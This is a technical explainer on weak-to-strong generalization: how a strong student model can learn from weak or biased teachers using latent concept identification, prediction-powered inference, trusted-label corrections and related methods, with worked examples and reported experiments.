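Suppose the squared error of each fitted parameter falls like n^(−α), ignoring logarithms. The error of the final estimate then falls like n^(−α/2), where n is the smaller of the number of teacher labels and the number of student answers. With a thousand labels from the teacher and a million answers from the student, n is a thousand.

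For the linear model, the 2025 paper gives α = 1/4, but α should be 1/2. The paper takes its value from *Convergence Rates for Gaussian Mixtures of Experts*, where Ho, Yang and Jordan (2019) prove a rate of n^(−1/4) for the error before squaring, whereas α refers to the squared error. Halving the error therefore takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data. With α = 1/4, the error would fall like n^(−1/8), and halving it would take 2⁸ = 256 times as much.

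Even that is slow, because Ho and colleagues let the researcher fit more concepts than exist. Suppose a concept has a coefficient of 1. A fit with one extra concept may split it into two equal parts, with coefficients of 0.9 and 1.1. The split leaves the average answer unchanged and adds only 0.01 times the squared input to the variance of the answers. If the coefficients are 0.95 and 1.05, the added variance is a quarter as large, and detecting it takes sixteen times as many answers.

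The figure of 256 does apply to a slightly richer model, in which each concept also has a constant term and an unknown variance. Splitting the constant in two adds the same variance for every input, and the fit can offset this by lowering its estimate of the random variation. With one surplus concept, Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rate of n^(−1/8) for the constant. Adding a constant term, as most analysts routinely would, can therefore make the components much harder to estimate.

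The weights are easier to estimate. In the linear model without a constant, Ho and colleagues' result implies that the error in the weights falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much data. If the fit has split a concept, the researcher has to add up the weights of its parts. That rate helps with identification, because only the weights are kept from the teacher's fit and the developer can usually generate as many of the student's answers as they are willing to.

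### When the teacher resembles the wrong concept

Now suppose the teacher still tries to mark the argument but is strongly influenced by style, with the rule (0.75, 0.6, 0.28). Its squared distance is 0.80 from the argument concept and 0.50 from the style concept, so Step 3 matches it to style and the student ends up marking style alone. The student's error is 0.667, twice that of its default and two and a half times the teacher's.

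| Method | Error when the teacher favours length | Error when the teacher favours style |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the student's default | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Copy the teacher | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Best blend of the default and the teacher | 0.113 | 0.267 |
| Closest weighted average of the student's concepts | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Match to the nearest concept | 0 | 0.667 |

Matching is the best method with the teacher who favours length and the worst with the teacher who favours style. The closest weighted average is slightly less accurate than matching with the first teacher but does far less damage with the second, because it can split its weight between the two concepts.

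The change is also abrupt. A teacher with the rule (0.65, 0.70, 0.30) matches argument and leaves no error, while one with (0.70, 0.65, 0.30) matches style and leaves an error of 0.667. If the marks vary around the rule with a standard deviation of 1, the gap of 0.05 between the teacher's coefficients for style and argument reaches two standard errors after about 9,600 labels. For the original teacher, whose coefficients differ by 0.8, about 40 labels are enough.

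The published proof underestimates how accurate the fits must be in such close cases because it adds squared distances and ignores the cross terms. Adding the distances themselves fixes the proof, and any fixed margin is still enough with unlimited data.

The outcome depends on which of the student's concepts is closest to the teacher's rule, not on the size of the teacher's error. A teacher with the rule (0, 0.1, 0.995) marks almost entirely on length and has an error of 0.600. Identification still corrects this error completely, because the student's only alternative to argument is style, which is even further from the teacher's rule. If the student also had a concept for length alone, (0, 0, 1), the teacher would match that concept instead. A real language model can judge length, so its wider knowledge gives it more concepts that the teacher's errors could resemble.

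Formally, the matching condition of Somerstep and colleagues requires a number c such that the squared distance to the right concept is below c, and the squared distance to every other concept is above c plus a positive margin. No value of c works for the teacher who favours style, because the squared distance is 0.80 to the right concept and only 0.50 to another. The condition therefore limits systematic error. It allows large errors in directions unlike the student's other concepts, but excludes errors that take the teacher too far towards one of them.

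We cannot tell from the labels whether the condition holds. A teacher who meant to mark style but was distracted by the argument could produce exactly the same labels as one who meant to mark the argument but was distracted by style, and the school would want opposite corrections for the two.

Refinement has the same weakness, because the marks of the teacher who favours style are on average more probable under the style concept.

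### Seeing how the teacher usually answers

To guard against a wrong match, the full procedure also uses answers that the teacher gave before it was adapted to the task, each paired with the student's answer to the same question under the same hidden concept. These pairs show how the teacher expresses each concept, so step 3 can compare the teacher's labels with the teacher's earlier answers instead of the student's.

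Suppose the pairs show that the teacher's usual version of marking argument is (0.7, 0.6, 0.39) and its usual version of marking style is (0.95, 0, 0.31). The teacher's rule on the new task, (0.75, 0.6, 0.28), is at a squared distance of about 0.01 from the first and 0.40 from the second. The rule is now correctly matched to argument, and the error falls from 0.667 to zero. Matching with this information can work even when the teacher's bias is large, provided the bias stays much the same from one setting to the other.

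The pairs are a substantial substitute for the noise model, but they may be hard to obtain because nothing makes two models adopt the same persona or approach when they answer a question separately. Somerstep and colleagues mostly consider cases where the teacher's earlier answers are unavailable. For these, they suggest comparing the teacher's components directly with the student's, as in the three-dimensional example.

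### Obstacles in a real language model

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, or whether its behaviour divides neatly into concepts at all. Ho and colleagues note that the number of components is rarely known in practice. Trying all the plausible numbers takes a lot of computation, and the sample may be too small to choose between them.

Underestimating the number of concepts can make the procedure useless. If the researcher fits one concept to the student that marks essays, the result is the average rule (0.7, 0.3, 0). The procedure must then match any teacher to that rule, so the student's error stays at 0.327. Overestimating the number is safer, but it leads to the slow rates described above and may split the student's concepts differently from the teacher's.

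Likelihood fitting is difficult even when the number of concepts is known. Expectation-maximisation may settle on a poor solution, as in Dawid and Skene's method for several teachers. Each component in the essay example has three coefficients, but for a language model each component is an entire way of writing. With ten concepts and 100,000 answers, a direct version of the algorithm would score a million answer-concept pairs in each round, then retrain ten models.

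Somerstep and colleagues describe their method as an "idealized procedure" that may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They developed it to show that existing methods leave room for improvement. In their small experiment with personas, they used simple clustering of the student's answers instead of likelihood fitting.

Another problem is that the procedure always returns the nearest concept, even when the student lacks the right one. Suppose the student can mark style or length but has never learned to assess an argument, and the teacher uses the original rule, (0, 0.8, 0.6). The nearest concept is length, at a squared distance of 0.8, so the student marks length alone and has an error of 0.667. Copying the teacher would have given an error of 0.133.

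A researcher cannot tell from a large distance between the teacher and the matched concept whether the teacher is poor or the student lacks the right concept. For example, the teacher who marked almost entirely on length was at a squared distance of 1.80 from the argument concept, even though that match was correct.

### Later theories

Two theories from 2026 describe what direct training can achieve when the student's prior knowledge is less complete. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that pretraining has narrowed the wanted feature to a small space of directions but has not identified it. The student generates inputs mostly from that space and trains on a transformed version of the teacher's scores.

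If the space has s dimensions, the number of training steps grows roughly like s^(3/2), however many features the inputs have. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 dimensions require about 1,000 steps, while no method could find the direction from ordinary inputs with 10,000 features using fewer than about 10,000 examples. Awano and Suzuki also show that the student keeps its knowledge of other tasks, under conditions that include giving those tasks a larger share of the network than the task being trained.

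The theorem requires the teacher's error to be at most about 1/√s, where s is the number of dimensions, or 10% for 100 dimensions. Even then, the error bound it gives is no lower than the teacher's own error. Knowing the hidden concepts approximately makes learning faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that this removes the teacher's bias.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, when the student is at distance r from the truth, training pulls it towards the truth with strength at least μr, and the teacher's bias can oppose this pull with strength up to φ. Progress is therefore guaranteed only while r is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, this limit is 0.2, and more labels do not reduce it.

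Pretraining matters in this model because the student is guaranteed to move towards the truth only if it starts near the right answer. For three common types of network unit, Yao and colleagues prove that the student can start 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the right direction, depending on the type. In simulations, it sometimes succeeded from about 50 degrees away. A student that starts at random fails even with true labels. Yao and colleagues cite the 2025 paper by Somerstep and colleagues, but the student in Yao's model still learns from the teacher's complete answers, so it picks up the teacher's distortions along with the weights.

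## How many trusted labels does it take to replace the missing noise model?

The methods so far replace the noise model with assumptions that a developer cannot confirm from the teacher's labels. Trusted labels give direct evidence of the teacher's errors, but each one takes an expert's time. The developer needs more of them when the decision depends on more of the noise model. Correcting an overall average requires estimating one number, the teacher's average error. Choosing weights for five teachers requires estimating four numbers, and a transition matrix for ten classes requires 90. Learning a separate error rate for every possible input would take so many trusted labels that the developer could train the student on them instead.

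### Correcting an average without a noise model

A teacher labels 1,000 answers and marks 60% of them as correct. An expert and the teacher then both label another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same source. The teacher marks 62 of these as correct, but only 57 are. It overstates the share by 5 points, and subtracting this from 60% gives an estimate of 55%.

This method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. If the true share of "yes" items is θ and the teacher labels a fraction p of items "yes", the average of its labels on the large set estimates p, and its average error on the trusted set estimates p − θ. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of θ. The teacher's errors can depend on the input in any way, and the method needs no model of them. But the trusted items have to be a random sample of the items in question.

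Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 trusted items. Suppose the teacher's net overstatement of 5 points comes from 10 wrong "yes" labels and 5 wrong "no" labels among those items. The trusted items then contribute a standard error of 3.8 points and the 1,000 others contribute 1.5, for a combined standard error of 4.1. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 63%. Having the teacher label a million more answers would reduce the standard error only to 3.8.

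The next table compares four estimates from the same data, using variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The true share is 55% and the teacher's "yes" rate is 60% in every row, and the last four columns give standard errors in percentage points:

| Wrong "yes" labels | Wrong "no" labels | Trusted labels alone | Inverting the error rates | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, tuned |
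|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 15% | 10% | 5.0 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The average error is 5 points in every row, but the estimates get worse as the teacher makes more mistakes that cancel out. With a teacher that is wrong a quarter of the time, the plain method does slightly worse than ignoring the teacher. The tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the teacher's labels a weight λ:

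estimate = trusted average + λ × (teacher's average on the large set − teacher's average on the trusted set).

In the example, setting λ to 0 leaves out the teacher and gives 57%, and setting it to 1 gives the plain estimate of 55%. The best λ in the last row is about 0.45. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard estimator has lower variance than this one with the best λ. They also prove that the plain method always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula, which inverts error rates measured on the same trusted labels.

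These formulas also give the number of trusted labels needed for a chosen precision. In the middle row, estimating the share to within 3 points takes about 1,060 trusted labels without the teacher. With unlimited teacher labels, it takes about 630, or 540 with tuning. This teacher therefore saves at most about half of the expert's work, and a more accurate one would save more.

Researchers increasingly use the method with language-model judges, whose labels are cheap. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that combine judges' labels with human feedback. Most assume that earlier answers do not affect which items humans label. A developer who requests more human comparisons whenever two models appear closely matched breaks that assumption, and the paper extends the method to rankings built this way.

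Like a transition matrix, a correction measured on one batch may not work on another. When 40% of the answers are long, the approval rate of the rater who approves every long answer is 20 points higher than the share of correct answers. When 80% are long, the rater approves 90% of the answers, and subtracting the same 20 points gives 70%, although only 50% are correct. The developer therefore needs trusted labels from the new batch.

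Knowing where a teacher errs makes each trusted label more useful. With 100 trusted labels spread at random over the first batch, the standard error of this rater's correction is 4 points. If the expert uses all 100 on long answers, the standard error falls to 2 points, which would take 400 labels with random checking. But the expert must already know that the rater judges short answers perfectly, because checking only long answers would not reveal mistakes on short ones.

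### Estimating the transition matrix

A corrected average does not train a student to answer individual questions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used trusted labels to correct the training itself. Their method, gold loss correction, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the teacher's labels, so that it predicts how likely the teacher is to give each label to an input.
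2. For each true class, average these predictions over the trusted examples of that class. The averages form one row of the transition matrix.
3. Train a new model to predict true labels. On the teacher's examples, multiply its predicted probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the teacher's labels. On trusted examples, compare the predictions with the true labels directly.

Step 2 assumes that, for a given input, the teacher's label is independent of the true label. This is reasonable for a teacher who sees only the input, and it always holds when the input determines the true label. Step 3 also assumes that a single matrix fits every input.

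Gold loss correction did very well when the researchers corrupted labels by class. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5% of labels trusted and the others flipped to a different class at varying rates, its average error was 6.6%. Training without a correction gave 53.3%, and training on the trusted labels alone gave 39.6%. A rival method published the same year by Ren and others, which used the trusted set to reweight training examples, had an average error of 27.3% across six CIFAR-10 settings, compared with 6.9% for gold loss correction.

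A harder test used a weak classifier as the teacher. The researchers trained a network briefly on true labels, then sampled labels from its predictions after flattening the probabilities, so that it often gave an unlikely label. Only 40% of its labels were right on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The table gives the student's error:

| Data | Trusted labels | Trained on trusted labels alone | Trained on all labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
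|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 62.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 31.3% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 82.4% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 | 52.2% | 56.9% | 40.8% |

With 500 trusted labels, the correction barely helped. The uncorrected student was already far better than its teacher, probably because the right label was still the most common one for most kinds of picture. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak classifier's labels had little bias, so we can learn little from the test about strongly biased teachers.

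Part of the later gain comes from training on the trusted labels, not from the matrix. With 5,000 trusted labels on CIFAR-10, a version that trained on them but estimated the matrix without them had an error of 22.9%. With the same number of trusted labels, a method that trained a model on them and used its predictions to improve the teacher's labels had an error of 17.8%, slightly better than gold loss correction. Estimating a matrix is most useful when there are too few trusted labels to train a good model.

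Gold loss correction does not correct the long-answer rater. It correctly estimates from the trusted labels that he approves all correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Step 3 then fits 0.4 + 0.6η to his approval rate, where η is the student's probability that an answer is correct. He approves every long answer, so the best fit for those is η = 1, and the student approves them all too. The matrix is right on average but wrong for both long and short answers. His labels on long answers carry no information, so with a separate matrix for them, the student would have to learn about long answers from the trusted labels alone.

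Two later methods, both from 2026, use trusted labels for training decisions without estimating a transition matrix.

### Choosing which teachers to learn from

A developer with several teachers has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate teachers may be the wrong choice. The teachers can make any errors, including shared ones, and the student trains on a weighted average of their labels, with weights that sum to 1. The student is a linear learner, such as a linear model fitted to the fixed features of a pretrained network, so training on the averaged labels gives the same weighted average of the students that each teacher would have produced alone.

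As in the essay example with the typed copies, the student inherits the part of the teachers' error that it can express and drops the rest. Its squared error is therefore

(what it cannot express of the truth) + (what it inherits from the teachers).

Suppose the first term is 2, and the teachers' average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With the same teachers, the student can do better or worse than they do, depending on which direction it can express. If it can express only the direction with error 1, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the teachers' 5. If it can express only the direction with error 4, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse.

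For example, examiner A might be biased by 2 marks for length and 1 for handwriting, and examiner B by 1 mark for length and 3 for handwriting, with each bias in the same direction for both. A's squared error is then 5 and B's is 10, and no weighted average of their marks is more accurate than A's marks alone. But a student that reads typed copies inherits only the length bias, so its squared error is 4 if it learns from A and 1 if it learns from B. Li and Cai prove that weighting teachers by accuracy can make the avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger.

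The right weights also depend on the truth, which the teachers' labels may not reveal. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers' labels are identical but the best weights are opposite. To illustrate with essays, suppose half are formal, half are long and half contain diagrams, all independently. Each feature adds marks when present and subtracts the same number when absent. The student reads the text but not the diagrams.

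| | Formal | Long | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1's marks | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Examiner 2's marks | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Right marks at a traditional school | +½ | 0 | +1 |
| Right marks at an informal school | −½ | 0 | −1 |

The examiners give the same marks at both schools, and any student trained on those marks is the same too. Its squared error depends on the school:

| | Traditional school | Informal school |
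|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on examiner 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Examiner 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on examiner 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for examiners 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Without trusted labels, we could not tell which weights to use, or whether a student trained on examiner 1 would be better or worse than the examiner, even with unlimited essays. Equal weights are the safest choice, and here their error is only 0.25 higher than that of the best weights. Even the best weights leave an error of 2, while a student trained on true marks would have an error of 1. The extra error comes from both examiners' preference for long essays, which no weighting can remove.

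### Counting the unresolved directions

The developer in this example is missing one number, the value of formal writing. To estimate it, the developer has an expert give some essays their correct marks, then averages those marks after reversing the sign for informal essays. The result is close to +½ at the traditional school and −½ at the informal one. With n trusted marks, the error due to imperfect weights averages 1/n. This is 0.25 with four marks, the same as with equal weights, and 0.01 with 100.

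With m teachers, the possible students differ from one another in at most m − 1 directions, and the developer needs to know the truth only along those. Li and Cai prove that, with n trusted labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most v × d/n, where v is an upper bound on the average square of the trusted labels after subtracting whatever the developer already knows about the truth, and d measures how many of these directions remain unresolved. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound does not depend on the student's number of features, so choosing among five teachers takes no more trusted labels for a student with a million features than for one with forty.

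Knowing how the teachers learned can reduce d further. If each teacher is a known linear function of the truth, its labels reveal part of the truth, and trusted labels have to supply only the part that no teacher's labels reveal. In simulations, reducing d from 8 to 2 cut the extra error from imperfect weights by a factor of four for the same number of trusted labels. Developers don't know these functions for language models, so d will usually be m − 1.

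One could also assume that, apart from a component proportional to the truth, each teacher's labels are unrelated to the predictions of students trained on the other teachers. With three or more teachers, this leaves only one unknown number, no matter how many teachers there are. The assumption resembles Dawid and Skene's independence assumption, but it can fail even when the errors in the teachers' labels are independent, because it concerns what the student learns. The teachers' labels are also not enough to confirm it.

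Deciding whether the student will beat the teachers' combined labels is a separate problem, and the number of trusted labels it takes grows with the inverse square of the expected gain or loss. Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many labels. The number grows slowly as more combinations are checked at once. In simulations, it rose from 175 labels for two unrelated combinations to 749 for 256.

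A developer could also train the student on the trusted labels and ignore the teachers. Li and Cai compare this with using the labels to weight the teachers, for normally distributed features. Suppose the noise in each trusted label has a variance of 1, the truth has an effective dimension of 200, and the best mixture of five teachers would leave an avoidable error of 0.1. With 500 trusted labels, training on those labels alone leaves an error of at least 200/500 = 0.4, while using them to weight the teachers leaves about 0.11. The advantage of weighting the teachers disappears at around 2,000 trusted labels, because more labels cannot reduce the 0.1 that comes from the teachers.

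Random sampling can miss rare but important cases. If 1% of essays are of a type on which the teachers disagree sharply, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. It takes about 300 trusted labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

These results hold for squared loss and a single linear learner whose settings do not change with the labels. Fine-tuning a whole language model meets that condition only approximately, and only when training changes the model very little. All the experiments use artificial data. In one experiment with deliberately structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34. Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers behave this way.

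### Having the teacher estimate the student's errors

Weighting can't remove an error that all the teachers share. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose using the teacher differently. Instead of training the student to match the teacher's answers, they train the teacher to predict the student's mistakes. The method needs a set of source inputs whose labels are right on average, and a set of unlabelled target inputs on which the student should do well. For numerical labels, it works as follows:

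1. Run the student on the source inputs and subtract the true labels from its predictions. The differences are the residuals.
2. Refit the teacher to predict these residuals from the inputs.
3. Use the refitted teacher to estimate the student's residuals on the target inputs.
4. Subtract a fraction of each estimated residual from the student's prediction for that input, and refit the student to the adjusted predictions.
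5. Repeat from step 1 until the student stops changing.

Suppose good arguments deserve 10 marks, and the teacher is too cautious, so it captures only 80% of any pattern it is fitted to. A student that matches the teacher's answers learns to give 8 marks. With the new method, the teacher estimates the gap between the student's marks and the correct ones. A student that starts at zero has a gap of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8 if it makes the full correction. The remaining gap is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6 and then to 9.92. The teacher underestimates the gap by 20% in every round, but the gap is smaller each time.

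Other biases do not disappear in this way. A teacher that cannot recognise originality will estimate every error related to originality as zero, so the student never corrects those errors. If a teacher adds 2 marks to its estimates for long essays, whatever quantity it is estimating, the student stops changing when its marks for those essays are 2 too low. The method therefore suits a teacher that is too simple or too cautious, but not one with biases like these.

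Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the two ways of using a teacher can differ greatly in error when the teacher and student are both kernel ridge regressions, which fit flexible curves but penalize complex ones. The teacher's penalty is too strong and stays fixed. For some problems of this kind, a student that matches the teacher's answers keeps an error above a fixed level, however much data there is and however well the developer tunes the student. The new method's error falls to zero at the best rate any method can achieve. In a typical case, its squared error falls like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

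That n counts labelled source inputs, so the method does not reduce the number of trusted labels needed. It transfers the information in a well-labelled set to inputs of a different kind. The developer must also be able to refit the teacher in every round, which is possible with a small model, for example, but not with a finished set of human ratings or a model that the developer can only query.

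In simulations with kernel methods and small neural networks, the error from matching the teacher's answers levelled off, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers also used ImageNette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The source photographs were clean and labelled, and the target photographs were pixelated or distorted. The teachers were small networks, deliberately limited to make them biased, and the student was a simple classifier. Both used features extracted by a pretrained network.

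Across 100 random splits of the data, matching the teacher's answers gave a slightly lower loss than the new method when the damage to the photographs was mild, but the new method did better when the damage was severe. With pixelated photographs, the new method helped students of both teachers, but with distorted ones its advantage was much larger for the more biased teacher. The extra work is therefore worthwhile only when the teacher's bias is large enough. The experiments did not include language models.

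### When the experts are also wrong

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct, at least on average. Chen and colleagues, for example, take the human label as the truth when they correct a language-model judge. If the experts overstate the share of correct answers by 3 points and the corrected estimate is 55%, the estimate without their bias would be 52%. More expert labels would narrow the interval around 55% but would not remove the bias.

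On difficult tasks, experts may be reliable only for the easier items. Suppose half the answers are hard to judge, and the teacher overstates the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points among these but makes no errors on the rest. Its overall error is 5 points, but measuring it only on easy items with trusted labels would give zero. A student trained on those items might still learn something that carries over to hard ones, but prediction-powered inference doesn't guarantee that the error estimate will carry over, because the easy items are not a random sample.

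## What have experiments on language models shown?

Burns and colleagues ran the first large weak-to-strong experiments in 2023, with students up to the size of GPT-4. Their results under direct training differed sharply between three kinds of task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Typically about half when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 |
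| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and rarely above 20% |

The last task is the closest to training on human judgments, and the students recovered least there.

Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on the teacher's label and partly on the student's own current best guess. Suppose the teacher says "no", the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its guess counts for three quarters of the loss. Training then pulls the student towards a probability of 0.75 instead of 0, so it keeps its answer. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's confidence adds information to the teacher's labels,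 but this helps only if the student is confident about what is true and not about what the teacher will approve.

The researchers measured how often students agreed with their teachers on items the teachers got wrong. Larger students agreed with these errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to imitate them. Some students were most accurate partway through training, then got worse as they fitted the teacher's labels more closely.

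Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the trained student with its teacher, but not with the same student before training. Suppose a teacher scores 50%, its student scores 65% and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is 0.5, but if the student scored 70% before training, the teacher's labels made it worse. Somerstep and colleagues objected to this omission in 2024, and they count a method as successful only if the student ends up better than it started.

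### Learning a persona

The pirate experiment measured content and style separately. GPT-4o scored each answer ten times on both, from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores. The test questions came from 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Students trained directly on the teacher's answers scored lower on content than the original model, and the drop was larger with worse teachers. Refinement kept content scores close to the original model's.

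Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods from the original weak-to-strong work. In bootstrapping, the small teacher trains a medium-sized model, which then trains the student. They could not run the confidence loss itself because they had no access to the student's weights, so they trained the student on two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one of its own. The table averages the scores of GPT-4o-mini over the two sets of questions:

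| Method | Content, Mistral 7B as teacher | Style, Mistral 7B | Content, Gemma 2B as teacher | Style, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.7 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 4.4 |

Models trained with bootstrapping learned the style and some of the mistakes. Training with the stand-in avoided most of the mistakes, but the models learned little of the style. Refinement came closest to teaching the style without the mistakes. Its results still depended on the teacher, and the average style score was only 4.9 when Falcon-7B supplied the examples.

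In 2025, Somerstep and colleagues used a similar test for the only experiment so far on latent concept identification. The questions came from Dolly, a public set of instructions. Falcon 7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and a small Mistral model served as teachers, and GPT-4o-mini was the student. The researchers treated the student as a mixture of a wanted and an unwanted persona, and proceeded as follows:

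1. Sample answers from the student and sort them into clusters with K-means++, which assigns each answer to the nearest cluster centre.
2. Find the cluster most similar to the teacher's answers.
3. Fine-tune the student on its own answers from that cluster.

Direct training again reduced the content scores. Refinement preserved content but transferred the persona incompletely. Identification did well on both, as the theory predicts.

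This was an easy test of the theory. Only one of the two personas was wanted, so the procedure just had to choose one cluster, and a pirate is easy to tell from an ordinary assistant. The procedure did not have to estimate any weights, as it would for the tutor that should give hints 20% of the time. Clustering would probably do worse there than the likelihood fitting in the theory, because it assigns each answer wholly to one cluster and so, like refinement, would count some poor solutions as hints. The experiment also did not test the case in which matching fails, because the teachers' factual mistakes did not resemble the unwanted persona.

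### Mathematics problems

Reasoning is a harder test because the teacher's mistakes affect the skill the student should learn. Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned three small teachers on correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve when trained directly on any teacher's solutions to either set, and often got much worse. Training on refined solutions improved it. With GPT-4o-mini as the student, refinement still beat direct training but improved little on the student's original performance.

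The 2025 paper repeated the GSM8K comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo and added a third student, trained on solutions written by GPT-4o. That student did best, followed by the one trained on refined solutions, while direct training taught no mathematical reasoning. The researchers treat GPT-4o's solutions as a stand-in for ideal labels and interpret the gap between the top two students as a sign that refinement leaves an avoidable error. But GPT-4o is better at mathematics than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its solutions may have taught the student something new. In that case, no method that relied on the student's existing knowledge could have closed the whole gap. The researchers did not try identification on mathematics.

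### Using feedback to repair the labels

After training a model on example answers, developers often add a second stage in which a judge compares pairs of the model's answers. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more probable while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable.

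Small models supplied both the answers for the first stage of training and the preference judgments for direct preference optimization (DPO). The students had 7 or 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were GSM8K math problems, writing database queries, and following instructions safely. After the first stage, every student beat its teacher but fell well short of the same model trained on correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the student worse. When the researchers replaced the small judge on GSM8K with one that had the correct answers, DPO worked, even when it started from the same flawed student.

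The penalty is hard to set. The student learns to produce outputs the judge wrongly favors if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty keeps it from changing enough to unlearn the errors from the first stage.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to edit the training data. The student writes its own version of each of the teacher's answers, the judge picks one of the two, and the student trains afresh on the edited set. The process then repeats. Suppose 40% of the teacher's answers and 50% of the student's are right, independently of each other, and the judge picks the right answer 70% of the time when exactly one of the two is right. Both are right in 20% of cases and exactly one is in 50%, so the edited set is 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 55% right.

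The result depends on the judge's accuracy. At 60%, the edited set would be no better than the student's own answers. A judge who preferred long answers, and so picked the right one only 30% of the time, would reduce the share of right answers to 35%, worse than the teacher's original set. Instead of a noise model, iterative label refinement therefore assumes that the judge can recognise a better answer often enough.

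Ye and colleagues found that their method improved on the first stage by more than DPO did in all four pairings of task and models, though by less than ten percentage points. Unlike the refinement in the pirate experiment, their method does not require the student to infer a hidden concept from the teacher's answers, so neither result is evidence for the other.

### Teachers with different expertise

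When several teachers label the data, a mixture model can estimate how far to trust each one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, build such a model into fine-tuning. Each teacher i has an expertise βᵢ between 0 and 1, and the probability of the label y among K options is

βᵢ × (student's probability of y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

The second term is a uniform guess. Training estimates the expertise values along with the student, without any true labels.

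Suppose there are four options and the student gives a label a probability of 0.6. The label keeps 96% of its usual influence on training if its teacher's expertise is 0.9, and 21% if it is 0.1. If the student gives the label a probability of only 0.05, these figures fall to 64% and 2%. The student's predictions therefore serve as a second judgment of each item, so the method, unlike Dawid and Skene's, works with a single label per item.

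In simulations, the students were versions of Flan-T5, a small language model, and three artificial teachers labelled multiple-choice questions. In the hardest setting, one teacher was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. The researchers varied how the teachers erred. Uniform noise spreads errors evenly over the wrong options, asymmetric noise concentrates them on one neighbouring option, and systematic noise gives each teacher a fixed rule for turning the right option into a wrong one. For the largest student, the average accuracy over five datasets was:

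| Noise | Ordinary training | REALM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 47.1% | 64.4% | 17.3 points |
| Asymmetric | 45.0% | 64.5% | 19.4 points |
| Systematic | 60.7% | 65.5% | 4.8 points |

Training on the true labels gave 70.7% accuracy. REALM was slightly more accurate under systematic noise than under the other two kinds of noise, but its gain over ordinary training was smallest there because ordinary training did much better. Ghiasvand and colleagues call systematic noise the hardest case because of this smaller gain.

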